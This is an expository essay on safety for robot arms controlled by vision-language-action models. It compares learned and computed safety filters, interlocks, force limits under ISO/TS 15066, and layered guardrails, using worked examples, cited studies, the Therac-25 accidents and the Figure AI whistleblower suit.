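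If the hand always approaches at the limit, the margin shrinks exponentially, as h(0)e^(−αt). It falls from 0.30 metres to 0.11 after half a second and 0.04 after one second, but never reaches zero. Any slower approach leaves a larger margin, so a hand that starts more than 0.2 metres away stays beyond that distance.

The motors must be able to follow this curve. At the start, the arm in the example must slow down at 1.2 metres per second squared (α × *v*). A gain of 10 would let the arm approach at 3 metres per second from the same distance, but it would then have to brake at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity.

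If the person moves towards the robot at speed *w*, the limit drops to α(*d* − 0.2) − *w*. At *w* = 1 metre per second, the limit in the example is −0.4, so the arm must back away at 0.4 metres per second or faster. The guarantee then holds only if there is room behind the arm.

A robot receives its commands one at a time, so *Your Model Already Knows* applies the condition once per command. The margin after the command must be at least (1 − γ) times the margin before it. At 20 commands per second, a gain of 2 corresponds to γ = 0.1, so each command may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. If the arm is near several obstacles, each one adds an inequality. A quadratic program, a standard optimisation that a computer can solve in milliseconds, finds the command closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy every inequality.

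### Reachability and backup controllers

Distance works as a safety margin for an arm that can stop almost at once, but a heavier or faster machine may be unable to avoid a collision even while the gap is still wide. Reachability analysis works backwards from the states that count as failure to find those from which failure can't be avoided. Suppose the hand in the example can only brake, at no more than 1.6 metres per second squared. If the gap is half a metre and the minimum is 0.2 metres, the hand has 0.3 metres in which to stop. It can do that from about 0.98 metres per second, because 0.98²/(2 × 1.6) ≈ 0.3. If it is moving at 1.1 metres per second, it will come closer than the minimum whatever the filter does.

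The Hamilton–Jacobi version, which some of the learned critics imitate, also assumes the worst movement the person could make. It yields the largest possible safe set, so the filter can leave the policy's actions unchanged until the robot reaches the edge of that set. The standard method takes a lot of computation because it divides the states into a grid. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so ten grid points for each would give 10¹⁴ combinations. Learned critics avoid the grid by training a network to estimate the answer, but the estimate doesn't come with a proof of safety.

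A predictive safety filter needs less computation, because it considers only the robot's current state. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* defines such a filter as one that checks whether the proposed command leaves a feasible path back to a safe set within a limited time. Switching to a verified backup controller is simpler still, because the engineer chooses the way back in advance. For example, a robot arm's backup controller might brake the arm along the path it was already following.

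Before each command, the filter simulates the proposed motion for one step and then the backup until the robot is at rest. If the whole simulated motion is safe, the command passes. Otherwise, the robot switches to the backup immediately. It can do so safely because the previous check showed that the backup would work from this point.

In the example, suppose each command lasts 50 milliseconds. A command to move at 0.9 metres per second would carry the hand 0.045 metres, and braking would take another 0.253. The total, 0.298 metres, is just within the 0.3 available, so the filter allows it. A command to move at 0.95 metres per second would need 0.33 metres, so the filter refuses it. The engineer has to verify the braking and the simulation, but not the policy, which might have billions of parameters.

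### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used backup switching in F-16s since 2014, in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. The pilot takes the place of the policy, and the calculation is the same whether the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

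The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 deaths, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of these. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, puts the totals saved at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

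The system has saved lives, which no filter for a VLA has yet been shown to do. However, neither count comes with the number of flight hours, unnecessary pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so we can't calculate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Protecting the aircraft is also easier than protecting the arm on the workbench, because mountains do not move and can be mapped years in advance, and a pull-up is nearly always available and safe. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, requires the system to activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground, which is much easier to achieve when the hazard is on a map.

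### Three filters for robot arms

Filters for robot arms usually have to find obstacles with cameras. They also have to decide which objects are obstacles, since an arm that avoided everything could not pick anything up. *Your Model Already Knows* bases this decision on the policy's own attention. VLAs contain many attention heads, components that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. In four trial runs of the policy π0.5, the researchers looked for the head that concentrated most on the object the arm was about to grasp, or on the place where it was about to put something down. The filter exempts whatever that head gives the most weight and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If no object gets clearly more weight than the others, the filter exempts nothing.

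The filter encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid, and the margin h is the space between two ellipsoids. A camera-based tracker updates the positions at every command. The researchers compared this filter with one that received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator but never updated it. The moving obstacles slid from one point to another in 1.5 seconds. The table gives averages over the four groups of simulated tasks.

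| | Collisions, still obstacles (%) | Collisions, moving obstacles (%) | Task success, moving obstacles (%) | Success without collision, moving obstacles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.3 | 76.3 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| Obstacle fixed at start | 20.8 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 25.5 |
| Obstacles tracked | 27.4 | 26.9 | 69.1 | 55.8 |

The filter that assumed a fixed obstacle worked well while its information was correct, but was almost useless once the obstacle moved. Tracking the obstacle solved most of this problem, though when obstacles were still, the tracking filter had somewhat more collisions than the filter with exact data. Both filters guard only the gripper, so the elbow and upper arm can still hit things. The researchers describe their barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

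*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm. Five ellipsoids cover these parts and the gripper, and each has its own inequality. At the start of a task, a vision-language model identifies the hazard, a detector locates it, and a depth camera supplies its shape. The filter then tracks points on the hazard from image to image and updates the hazard's ellipsoid four times a second. Solving the inequalities takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

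Agarwal tested six kinds of hazard motion in simulation, from standing still to moving back and forth over 300 millimetres. The arm displaced the hazard by more than 1 millimetre in 65.6 percent of runs without the filter and 27.3 percent with it, while task success was 62.9 percent without the filter and 61.4 percent with it. Runs with contact fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent. On a small physical arm, the filter reduced the runs in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, and the completed placements from 13 to 11.

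The filter fell well short of the theory even when Agarwal gave it the hazard's exact shape and motion. In the condition where the hazard moved 300 millimetres away and stopped, the arm still disturbed it in 18.4 percent of runs, compared with 22.4 percent using the cameras and 46.0 percent without a filter. Most of the failures with the cameras therefore had some cause other than poor vision. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the wrist and forearm move when the gripper does. When no command satisfies all the inequalities, it executes the policy's original command, so it gives no protection in those cases.

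The hazard in the battery study is a short circuit, which a piece of metal can cause without a collision if it comes close to both terminals of a charged cell at once. In simulation, the policy OpenVLA carried grocery items past a battery module, and the researchers counted a hazard whenever the carried item came within 20 millimetres of both terminals. This happened in 26.9 percent of unfiltered runs. The filter applied a rule that kept the item at least 10 millimetres from each terminal and made the arm retreat when a command would have brought the item closer. This reduced the figure to 1.6 percent. Task success was almost the same, at 44.3 percent with the filter and 44.8 percent without it.

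The designers wrote this computed filter's rule from the geometry of the terminals and did not need to record any near-misses. In a separate test, a monitor that waited for contact did not change the hazard rate, and two thirds of the hazards occurred without the item touching anything.

However, the result depended on the retreat. An approximate barrier projection with the same 10-millimetre rule lets the item hover near the edge, and it left hazards in 15.6 percent of runs. When the robot held still instead, hazards remained in 4.7 percent of runs, but task success dropped to 14.6 percent.

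### What the proof takes for granted

According to Agarwal, the barrier keeps an arm safe if the hazard does not move, the filter has the exact state and geometry, the arm starts in a safe state, and there is always a permitted command, which the arm carries out continuously and just as the model predicts. A working robot meets few of these conditions exactly.

Errors in the estimated state are the simplest to work through. Suppose the sensor reads a gap of 0.5 metres between the robot's hand and the person when the true gap is 0.4. The filter then allows 0.6 metres per second, although the limit should be 0.4. If the error persists and the hand moves at the filter's limit, it crosses the 0.2-metre minimum after about 0.55 seconds and ends up about 0.1 metres from the person. No alarm sounds, because the inequality holds throughout for the measured gap. This is a silent failure in Or's sense,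 and it occurs even though the filter's proof is correct.

The experiments show similar losses. When Agarwal moved a hazard 25 millimetres from the position stored in the filter, 82 percent of the reduction in collisions remained. At 50 millimetres, only 28 percent remained. In the battery tests, random errors in the terminal positions with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres raised the hazard rate from 1.6 to 9.4 percent. Errors half that size in the estimated dimensions of the carried item raised it to 12.0 percent. A filter that underestimates the item's size overestimates its clearance from both terminals, whereas separate errors in the two terminal positions can partly cancel.

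The model of the robot's motion can also be wrong. If the hand from the backup example is carrying something heavy and brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared instead of 1.6, the command that passed with 2 millimetres to spare takes the hand about 8 centimetres into the forbidden zone. VLAs add a complication because the policy usually commands the position of the gripper, and a separate controller works out how the joints should get it there. A barrier on the gripper's position protects the real arm only as well as that controller follows the command.

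The list of hazards is harder to fix than either of these, because no calculation can show what is missing from it. In 6 of 624 runs, Agarwal's vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name for the hazard, and the filter guarded another object. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the list depends on the policy's attention, so if the policy heads for the wrong object, the filter may exempt that object.

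Some hazards cannot be expressed as distances, such as the slips that the geometric layer missed in Shan and colleagues' trials. So the claim that the filter works whatever the policy proposes holds only for hazards that someone has specified.

### Margins for uncertainty and their cost

Control theorists have an answer to errors in the state estimate, which is to include the largest possible error in the inequality. If the sensor can overstate the gap by at most *e*, the speed limit becomes

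*v* ≤ α(*d* − *e* − 0.2),

where *d* is now the measured gap. With *e* = 0.1 metres and a reading of 0.5, the limit is 0.4 metres per second, which is safe even if the sensor is off by the full amount. Engineers can treat a weak brake in the same way by calculating with the lowest braking rate they expect. Agarwal notes that such robust barriers exist for bounded estimation errors, and proposes adding error bounds and the hazard's speed to the multi-link filter.

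This margin restricts the robot even when the sensor reading is correct. In the example, the robot approaches a third more slowly and cannot come closer than 0.3 metres, so it cannot do a task that requires working 0.25 metres from somebody.

Delay makes the margin much larger. Agarwal's filter updates the hazard's position every quarter of a second. The simulated hazards moved at 50 millimetres per second, so they covered about 12 millimetres between updates, but a person's hand moving at 1 metre per second would cover 0.25 metres. Adding that to the 0.1 metres for sensor error and the required 0.2 metres gives a margin of 0.55 metres. The robot would have to back away from anyone half a metre away, even someone standing still, so at a shared workbench it might never get the mug to the shelf.

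To measure how quickly refusals grow with the margin, the battery study ran the policy without a filter and then checked which commands each rule would have rejected. A keep-out zone of 20 millimetres around each terminal would have rejected 10.9 percent of commands, and one of 40 millimetres 41.9 percent. A rule that applied only when the item was near both terminals at once would have rejected 0.2 and 3.7 percent at the same distances. Describing the hazard more precisely can therefore avoid many refusals at a given margin. But the two rules did about equally well when the researchers chose a suitable margin for each and used retreat as the fallback, so designers should not compare rules at a single margin.

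A filter can refuse commands without lowering task success. In Agarwal's tests with still hazards, about 60 percent of runs succeeded with or without the filter. Nearly every failed run without the filter included a collision. Adding the filter made many failures harmless, raising the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor a finished task from 1.5 percent to 21.9 percent. Operators who have to restart the robot after about one run in five may still be tempted to narrow the filter's safety margin.

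It is also unclear how to obtain a trustworthy value of *e*. The sensors in a robot's joints have known tolerances, so the argument is strongest for limits that involve only the robot and fixed surroundings, such as keeping the gripper above the table. A network that finds people in camera images has no comparable tolerance. It may usually locate a hand to within a few centimetres but occasionally miss it altogether, and widening the margin around detected hands does not protect a hand the network has missed.

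Engineers can estimate from test data how often this happens, for example with the conformal calibration that Mootz and colleagues used, but the resulting probability applies only to scenes like those in the test. If a robot relies on cameras to find people, the risk of injury depends on the error rate of a learned component, even if every equation in the filter is correct.

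## The case for relying on interlocks and independent safety circuits

When a gate with an interlock switch opens, the switch breaks a circuit and cuts power to the motors, regardless of what the policy proposed or how a filter judged it. The switch does this without having to detect a person in a camera image. Engineers in functional safety, the discipline concerned with protective systems whose failure could injure people, want protection against injury to depend on equipment like this, which should be simple enough to test completely, separate from the controller it supervises, and built from parts with known failure rates. In their view, a learned filter should get no credit in the safety case, because nobody can test its response to every possible image.

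The filter can stay on even though it counts for nothing in the safety assessment. It may still prevent some broken mugs and spare the operator some stops. But the designer works out how much protection people need as if the filter were absent, so the stop circuit must protect them no matter what the policy commands or when.

Safe-Guard's measured miss rates show why these engineers are so strict. If the policy on the workbench proposed one movement an hour that could injure someone, the filter would let one through about every 13 hours on familiar tasks and every 2.6 hours on unseen ones. A designer who wanted to count the filter as risk reduction would have to know which rate applied, and that could change whenever somebody put a new object on the bench. The gate switch works equally well with any object, and it needs no new tests when the developer retrains the policy.

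Generative Bionics, which makes humanoid robots, takes a similar view. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci says that being clever on average is different from being safe in the worst case. The company's humanoid, Gene.01, combines AI and a touch-sensitive skin with independent safety-critical control. Its first tests in a working shipyard are due in early 2027, so there is no operating record yet.

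### From the gate to the motor

A guard interlock is a switch that cuts a robot's power when someone opens the gate in its safety fence. Current flows through the switch while the gate is closed. A cut wire, a loose plug or a power failure interrupts the current just as opening the gate does, so the most common electrical faults also stop the robot. If the robot takes a long time to stop, a bolt can hold the gate shut until the motion has ended. After the gate is closed again, the robot stays off until someone outside checks that the cell is empty and presses a reset button.

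The switch protects only people who go through the gate. In two accidents in the 1980s, robots crushed workers who had entered another way, although the switches had not failed. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. Unhooking the safety fence would have disconnected the robot's power, but he climbed over it, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would turn the robot off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap from the floor instead of using the interlocked entrance, and the back end of a robot crushed him.

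An emergency stop depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching a button, so designers add it to other safeguards and never use it to replace them. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers the last 30 centimetres to a person's hand in 0.3 seconds, which is barely enough time to notice it. With a "deadman" switch, by contrast, the operator has to keep pressing, and the robot stops when they let go. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists this switch among the safeguards for shared workspaces.

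A laser scanner replaces the fence with an invisible boundary. It sweeps pulses of light across the floor, times the reflections, and cuts its output signal when something appears inside a set field. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) identifies ISO 13855 as the standard for such contactless safeguards, and ISO 13857 as the one for the size and position of fences. The field has to be deep enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches the hazard. Suppose the scanner, logic and brakes together need half a second. At 1.6 metres per second, a usual design value for walking, a person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The designer adds an allowance for an outstretched arm, say 1.1 metres, so the field has to reach 1.9 metres beyond the hazard. This suits a robot that people approach only occasionally, but not the one at the shared workbench, where a person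 would stand inside the field all day and keep the robot from moving.

Safety-rated monitoring inside the robot's controller lets the arm move while people are near. Two sets of sensors measure the position of each joint, two processors calculate the speed, and either processor can stop the robot if the speed exceeds a fixed limit. The controller can monitor force in the same way, using motor currents or torque sensors in the joints. A force limit takes effect only after the arm touches something, so it limits how hard the arm presses but cannot prevent the contact.

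All these devices ultimately act on the motor. An electric motor keeps turning only while transistors in the drive switch current through its windings in the right sequence. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate paths. Even if transistors fail by short-circuiting, they can at worst jerk the motor through part of a turn, because a steady current cannot keep it rotating. Spring-loaded brakes then hold the arm up against gravity. A humanoid is harder to stop safely because it may fall over when its motors lose power.

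### How two channels expose a fault

A single gate switch can fail without anyone noticing. If its contact welds shut, current keeps flowing when the gate opens, so the robot keeps moving. Designers therefore use two contacts, each wired to its own input of a safety relay. Both contacts conduct while the gate is closed and stop conducting when it opens.

If contact A welds shut, B still opens the next time somebody opens the gate, and the relay cuts the power on that signal alone. The relay also detects that the two signals differ and blocks any restart until someone replaces the switch. The protection therefore works throughout the first fault, though the operator loses some production.

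The output side also has two contactors (heavy-duty relays) in series in the motor's supply, so that either can cut it. An auxiliary contact on each shows whether its main contacts have opened. If one contactor has stuck closed, the safety relay blocks the next start. Many circuits also send very short test pulses down the wires to detect a short circuit between two cables before anyone needs the stop.

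Comparing the channels makes a loss of protection much less likely. Suppose each contact fails dangerously once in a million hours on average. Over 20 years of continuous operation, about 175,000 hours, each has a 16 percent chance of failing. Without a comparison, the first failure stays hidden, and the chance that both have failed by the end is 2.6 percent. If somebody opens the gate every hour and the relay compares the signals each time, the protection fails only if both contacts fail within the same hour. The chance of that over 20 years is about 1 in 6 million.

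Real circuits do worse than this, because heat, vibration or a bad batch of switches can damage both contacts at once. The circuit also compares the contacts only when the gate moves, so if the gate stays closed for a year, a welded contact can go undetected for that long. The method is still sound, but it depends on there being one correct answer on which both contacts should always agree. Two networks monitoring the workbench would disagree about many harmless scenes, so a circuit that stopped the arm at every disagreement would stop it constantly.

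### The Therac-25 accidents

Advocates of hardware interlocks often cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Without the target in place, the strong beam would burn the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks that prevented this, but the designers of the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

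*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) describes two software errors in the radiation therapy machine. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the machine could fire the strong beam with its parts set for electrons. The other error occasionally made the machine skip the check on the position of those parts. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. The manufacturer's safety analysis had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the figure.

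The Therac-20 makes this case persuasive because its software also contained the first of these errors, but its interlocks stopped the beam, and the only damage was a few blown fuses. The accidents are strong evidence against replacing an interlock with a program that seems to do the same job. They are weaker evidence against adding a filter to a robot that keeps its interlocks. They also do not rule out software in protective systems, since safety-rated controllers run programs too, though under much stricter design and testing rules.

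### How fast an arm may touch someone

An open workbench has no gate, and a scanner would keep the robot stopped. The remaining approach in this tradition, known in robot standards as power and force limiting, is to let the arm touch people but never hard enough to hurt them. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) accepts force limits as a protective measure alongside light curtains and scanners, provided the designer keeps contact to a minimum.

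ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, contains a method for turning a permitted force into a permitted speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out its derivation. The model treats the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the flesh. When an arm of effective mass m_R strikes a body part of effective mass m_H at speed *v*, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed an energy of ½μ*v*², where μ is the reduced mass:

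μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H).

A spring of stiffness *k* that presses with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal, with *F* at its permitted maximum, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μ*k*).

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce the specification's values for the human body. The chest has a permitted force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The hand has the same permitted force but is three times as stiff, at 75 newtons per millimetre, and has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the payload. Zanella and colleagues put this at about 5.5 kilograms for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no gripper attached.

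For the chest, the reduced mass is 1/(1/5.545 + 1/40) = 4.87 kilograms. In standard units the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, so

v_max = 140 / √(4.87 × 25,000) = 140 / 349 = 0.40 metres per second.

For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the permitted force everywhere except on the skull and face, and the permitted speed doubles with it. The table gives the results for the chest and the hand, with an extra row for a hand that the arm presses against the bench. A trapped hand cannot recoil, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite.

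| Contact with a 5.5 kg arm | Reduced mass (kg) | Speed limit at 140 N (m/s) | Speed limit at 280 N (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 4.87 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hand, free to move | 0.54 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Hand, trapped | 5.55 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The free hand has the higher speed limit because it is light and the arm knocks it aside. Raising the robot's effective mass to 200 kilograms lowers the free hand's 140-newton speed limit only from 0.69 to 0.66 metres per second, but lowers the chest's limit from 0.40 to 0.15.

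The last row of the table matters most at a workbench, and the standard looks weak there. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification handles trapping only through the lower force limit and still assumes that the body part can recoil. This gives a speed limit of 0.69 metres per second for the hand, whereas a calculation for a trapped hand gives 0.22. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the limits in sequence, allowing 280 newtons in the first half second and 140 after that. A trapped hand could then take an impact at 0.43 metres per second if the robot arm reduced its force in time. The same hand and arm can therefore have three different speed limits, depending on how the engineer interprets the rules.

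The estimate of the robot's mass can also be too high or too low. An arm's effective mass, the resistance a person feels when it strikes them, depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. According to Zanella and colleagues, the half-the-mass rule usually makes the speed limit stricter than necessary, but in some postures the effective mass is higher than the rule assumes and the limit is too high. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm yield to a push as if it were lighter, which would permit higher speeds. A functional-safety engineer would want that controller to meet the same standard as the stop circuit, since the person's protection would depend on it.

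The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally begins well before injury, so the limits leave a safety margin, although nobody has shown how large it is for children or frail people. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot installations, includes the limits and the method unchanged as Annex M. The new edition also drops the idea of a "collaborative robot" and applies the word "collaborative" only to applications, because an arm that is safe by itself may hold a dangerous tool.

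Guidance from DGUV (2022) requires measuring the actual impact with a suitable device, not just calculating a speed, and converting the result if the device's spring differs in stiffness from the body part. This is an advantage of the approach, because an inspector can set up the contact, read the force and compare it with a limit. No one can test a filter's judgement that a scene is safe in this way.

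### Blades, hot drinks and slow arms

The measured force is a poor guide to the danger of a knife. The tabulated limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted force shrinks in proportion to the area. A blunt edge 5 centimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide covers 0.05 square centimetres, so the permitted force on the hand would fall from 140 to 7 newtons, and the speed from 0.69 to about 0.03 metres per second. Even this calculation models the edge as a narrow block pressing on a spring, whereas a sharp edge cuts the skin. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea, who was responsible for technical compliance at Universal Robots, asking whether a weak, force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable application.

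A robot arm can spill hot coffee while moving well within its speed limit, and the coffee can burn somebody without any measurable contact force. An emergency stop might even cause the spill. Interlocks and force limits therefore do not prevent the hazards that supporters of learned filters care about most, and declining to count the filter as a safety measure does not address those hazards either. The functional-safety approach is to change the task by putting a lid on the cup, fitting a sheath over the blade, or doing the cutting behind a fence. This is good advice for a factory, where an engineer decides in advance what the robot will handle, but it would rule out much of what people want from a robot in a kitchen.

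Speed is the other difficulty. Unless the robot can tell which part of the body it might hit, the designer has to assume the face, where the force limit is 65 newtons and is not doubled for brief contact. This limits the Panda to 0.15 metres per second if the head can recoil and 0.10 if it might be trapped. At 0.10 metres per second, the arm needs 6 seconds to carry a mug 60 centimetres. Zanella and colleagues estimate that an arm which could rule out both trapping and contact with the face could move more than ten times as fast. That may be somewhat optimistic, since their speeds for the hand are well above those the tabulated forces give, but the table above already shows an eightfold difference, from 0.10 metres per second for a head that might be trapped to 0.80 for a brief touch on the chest.

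*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a looser rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. That speed is two and a half times the limit just calculated for a trapped face, so the rule is inconsistent with the contact model.

The same work criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when everyone is far away. A scanner can partly solve this by letting the arm speed up when the area is empty, but the area around a shared bench is never empty. To go faster there, the robot would have to recognise faces and hands reliably. Zanella and colleagues write that most industrial installations lack such perception, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough. A designer who adds it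 anyway is again relying on a learned component.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A stop circuit also protects people only if the manufacturer builds it and keeps it in the design. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI, has accused the company of neglecting this. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

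*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, summarizes the main allegations in the complaint. Impact tests allegedly showed that the Figure 02 robot could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull. One robot allegedly struck and deeply dented a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. Gruendel also alleges that the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons and had no formal system for recording near misses. He had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, and his last warnings were about the robot's force and the end of work on safety certification.

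Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his allegations in court. As of 6 December 2026, no claim in the case had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), so the suit is not evidence that the robots are dangerous. But if the test results are as Gruendel describes, the contact model would not allow such movements near a person under any interpretation, because the limit for the skull is 130 newtons.

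### The four kinds of safeguard compared

The response times in the table are measured from input to decision. They exclude the time the arm takes to brake, which is often several tenths of a second. The times for the two filters come from the experiments described earlier, and those for the safety-rated controller and the interlock are typical of commercial equipment.

| Safeguard | Input | Response time | Typical failure | Available evidence |
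|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter | Camera images, robot state, proposed commands | 22 to 32 ms per check, but one check may cover a second of motion | Passes a hazard unlike its training examples | Error rates on stored cases, and trials in simulation and on a few real arms |
| Computed filter | Robot state, positions and shapes of obstacles, stated limits | About 2 ms for the inequalities alone, up to 49 ms for a whole filter | Passes a command because a position is wrong or a hazard is not on the list | Proofs under stated assumptions, trials on arms, and aircraft rescues |
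| Safety-rated controller | Joint positions and speeds, motor currents or torques | Tens of milliseconds | Enforces a limit that does not fit the hazard, such as a force limit for a blade | Component failure rates, fault tests, measured contact forces |
| Interlock | Position of a gate or guard | Tens of milliseconds | Somebody climbs over the fence or defeats the switch | Component failure rates, tests of every switch position, decades of industrial use |

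## The case for several layers, and what happens when they fail together

An interlock does not protect people from hot coffee, and nobody can calculate in advance how often a learned filter will fail to detect a hand. The obvious response is to use both, along with a computed filter to prevent collisions. Few engineers object to this in principle, but they disagree about how much protection the combination adds. That depends on whether the safeguards tend to fail in the same situations.

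### Monitors and gates outside the policy

The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues from examples, and reports no experiments, that no single safeguard can cover everything that might go wrong. Some hazards are physical, such as a collision or excessive force. Others depend on context, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove instead of a shelf. Human-centred hazards arise when people misjudge what the robot will do or trust it too much. A computed filter can enforce a distance but cannot infer that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous. A large model might infer that, but too slowly to prevent a collision.

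They therefore propose two layers outside the policy. A monitoring layer tracks the robot's perception, plans and commands and estimates the risk. An intervention layer acts on these estimates through two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan and request another, or prompt the user to clarify. Every motor command must pass through the action gate, which can change or block it just before the robot carries it out.

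The gates have to exchange more than approvals and rejections. Suppose a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. In Kim and colleagues' version, the monitor converts the hazard into a minimum distance, say 1.0 metre for a hot pan instead of 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep that distance. Without such coordination, each gate applies its own strictest rule and the robot may hardly move.

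*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for using several layers. It tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as controllers of a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Harm rates ranged from 9 to 77 percent, counting potential harm such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. The study then added one gate that checks the instruction, another that checks each action, and a third that checks steps such as pouring or opening the gripper. Harm fell for all six models, and four caused none in the physical tasks. But all three gates used the same kind of decision model, so the result is better evidence for checking at several moments than for combining different safeguards.

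### Safety trained into the policy

A filter checks a movement only after the policy has chosen it, when the arm may already be carrying the knife on the wrong side of the bench. A policy that recognised the danger would have taken another route from the start, and the robot would not have needed to refuse or retreat. *SafeDojo* (2026) similarly notes that safeguards added at run time do not train the policy to reduce the harm it causes over a whole task. Safe-Guard is also several hundred times smaller than the policy it supervises, so it would be odd to rely on the filter alone to recognise danger.

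Training can greatly improve safety. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a safety critic like those in learned filters, but during training. The policy learns to pursue its task where the critic predicts that recovery is possible, and to return to safety elsewhere. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, this reduced the accumulated safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA, an earlier training method, and raised task success by 13 percentage points. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) rewinds an agent's unsafe run to the step that caused the violation, has the agent generate a safe alternative, and trains it on the pair. With objects absent from training, the agent completed roughly ten times as many tasks safely as before. That increase may have started from a very low base, though, and the agent plans household steps, so the result may not carry over to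 policies that control a robot arm.

Google DeepMind has the most prominent programme of this kind. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, the laboratory's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. The model can notice someone approaching too closely and stop the robot. The announcement gives no rates for either ability. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model the laboratory tested in 2025 violated at least 30 percent of the constraints when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and camera images. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), when a successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November 2026, Google also reported that its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 99.5 percent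 resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but argue that nothing stands between a trained policy and the motors when the training fails, which is most likely in situations it did not cover. Training is also harder to improve for robots than for chatbots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that physical attempts are expensive to collect and that a robot exploring unsafe actions can do damage.

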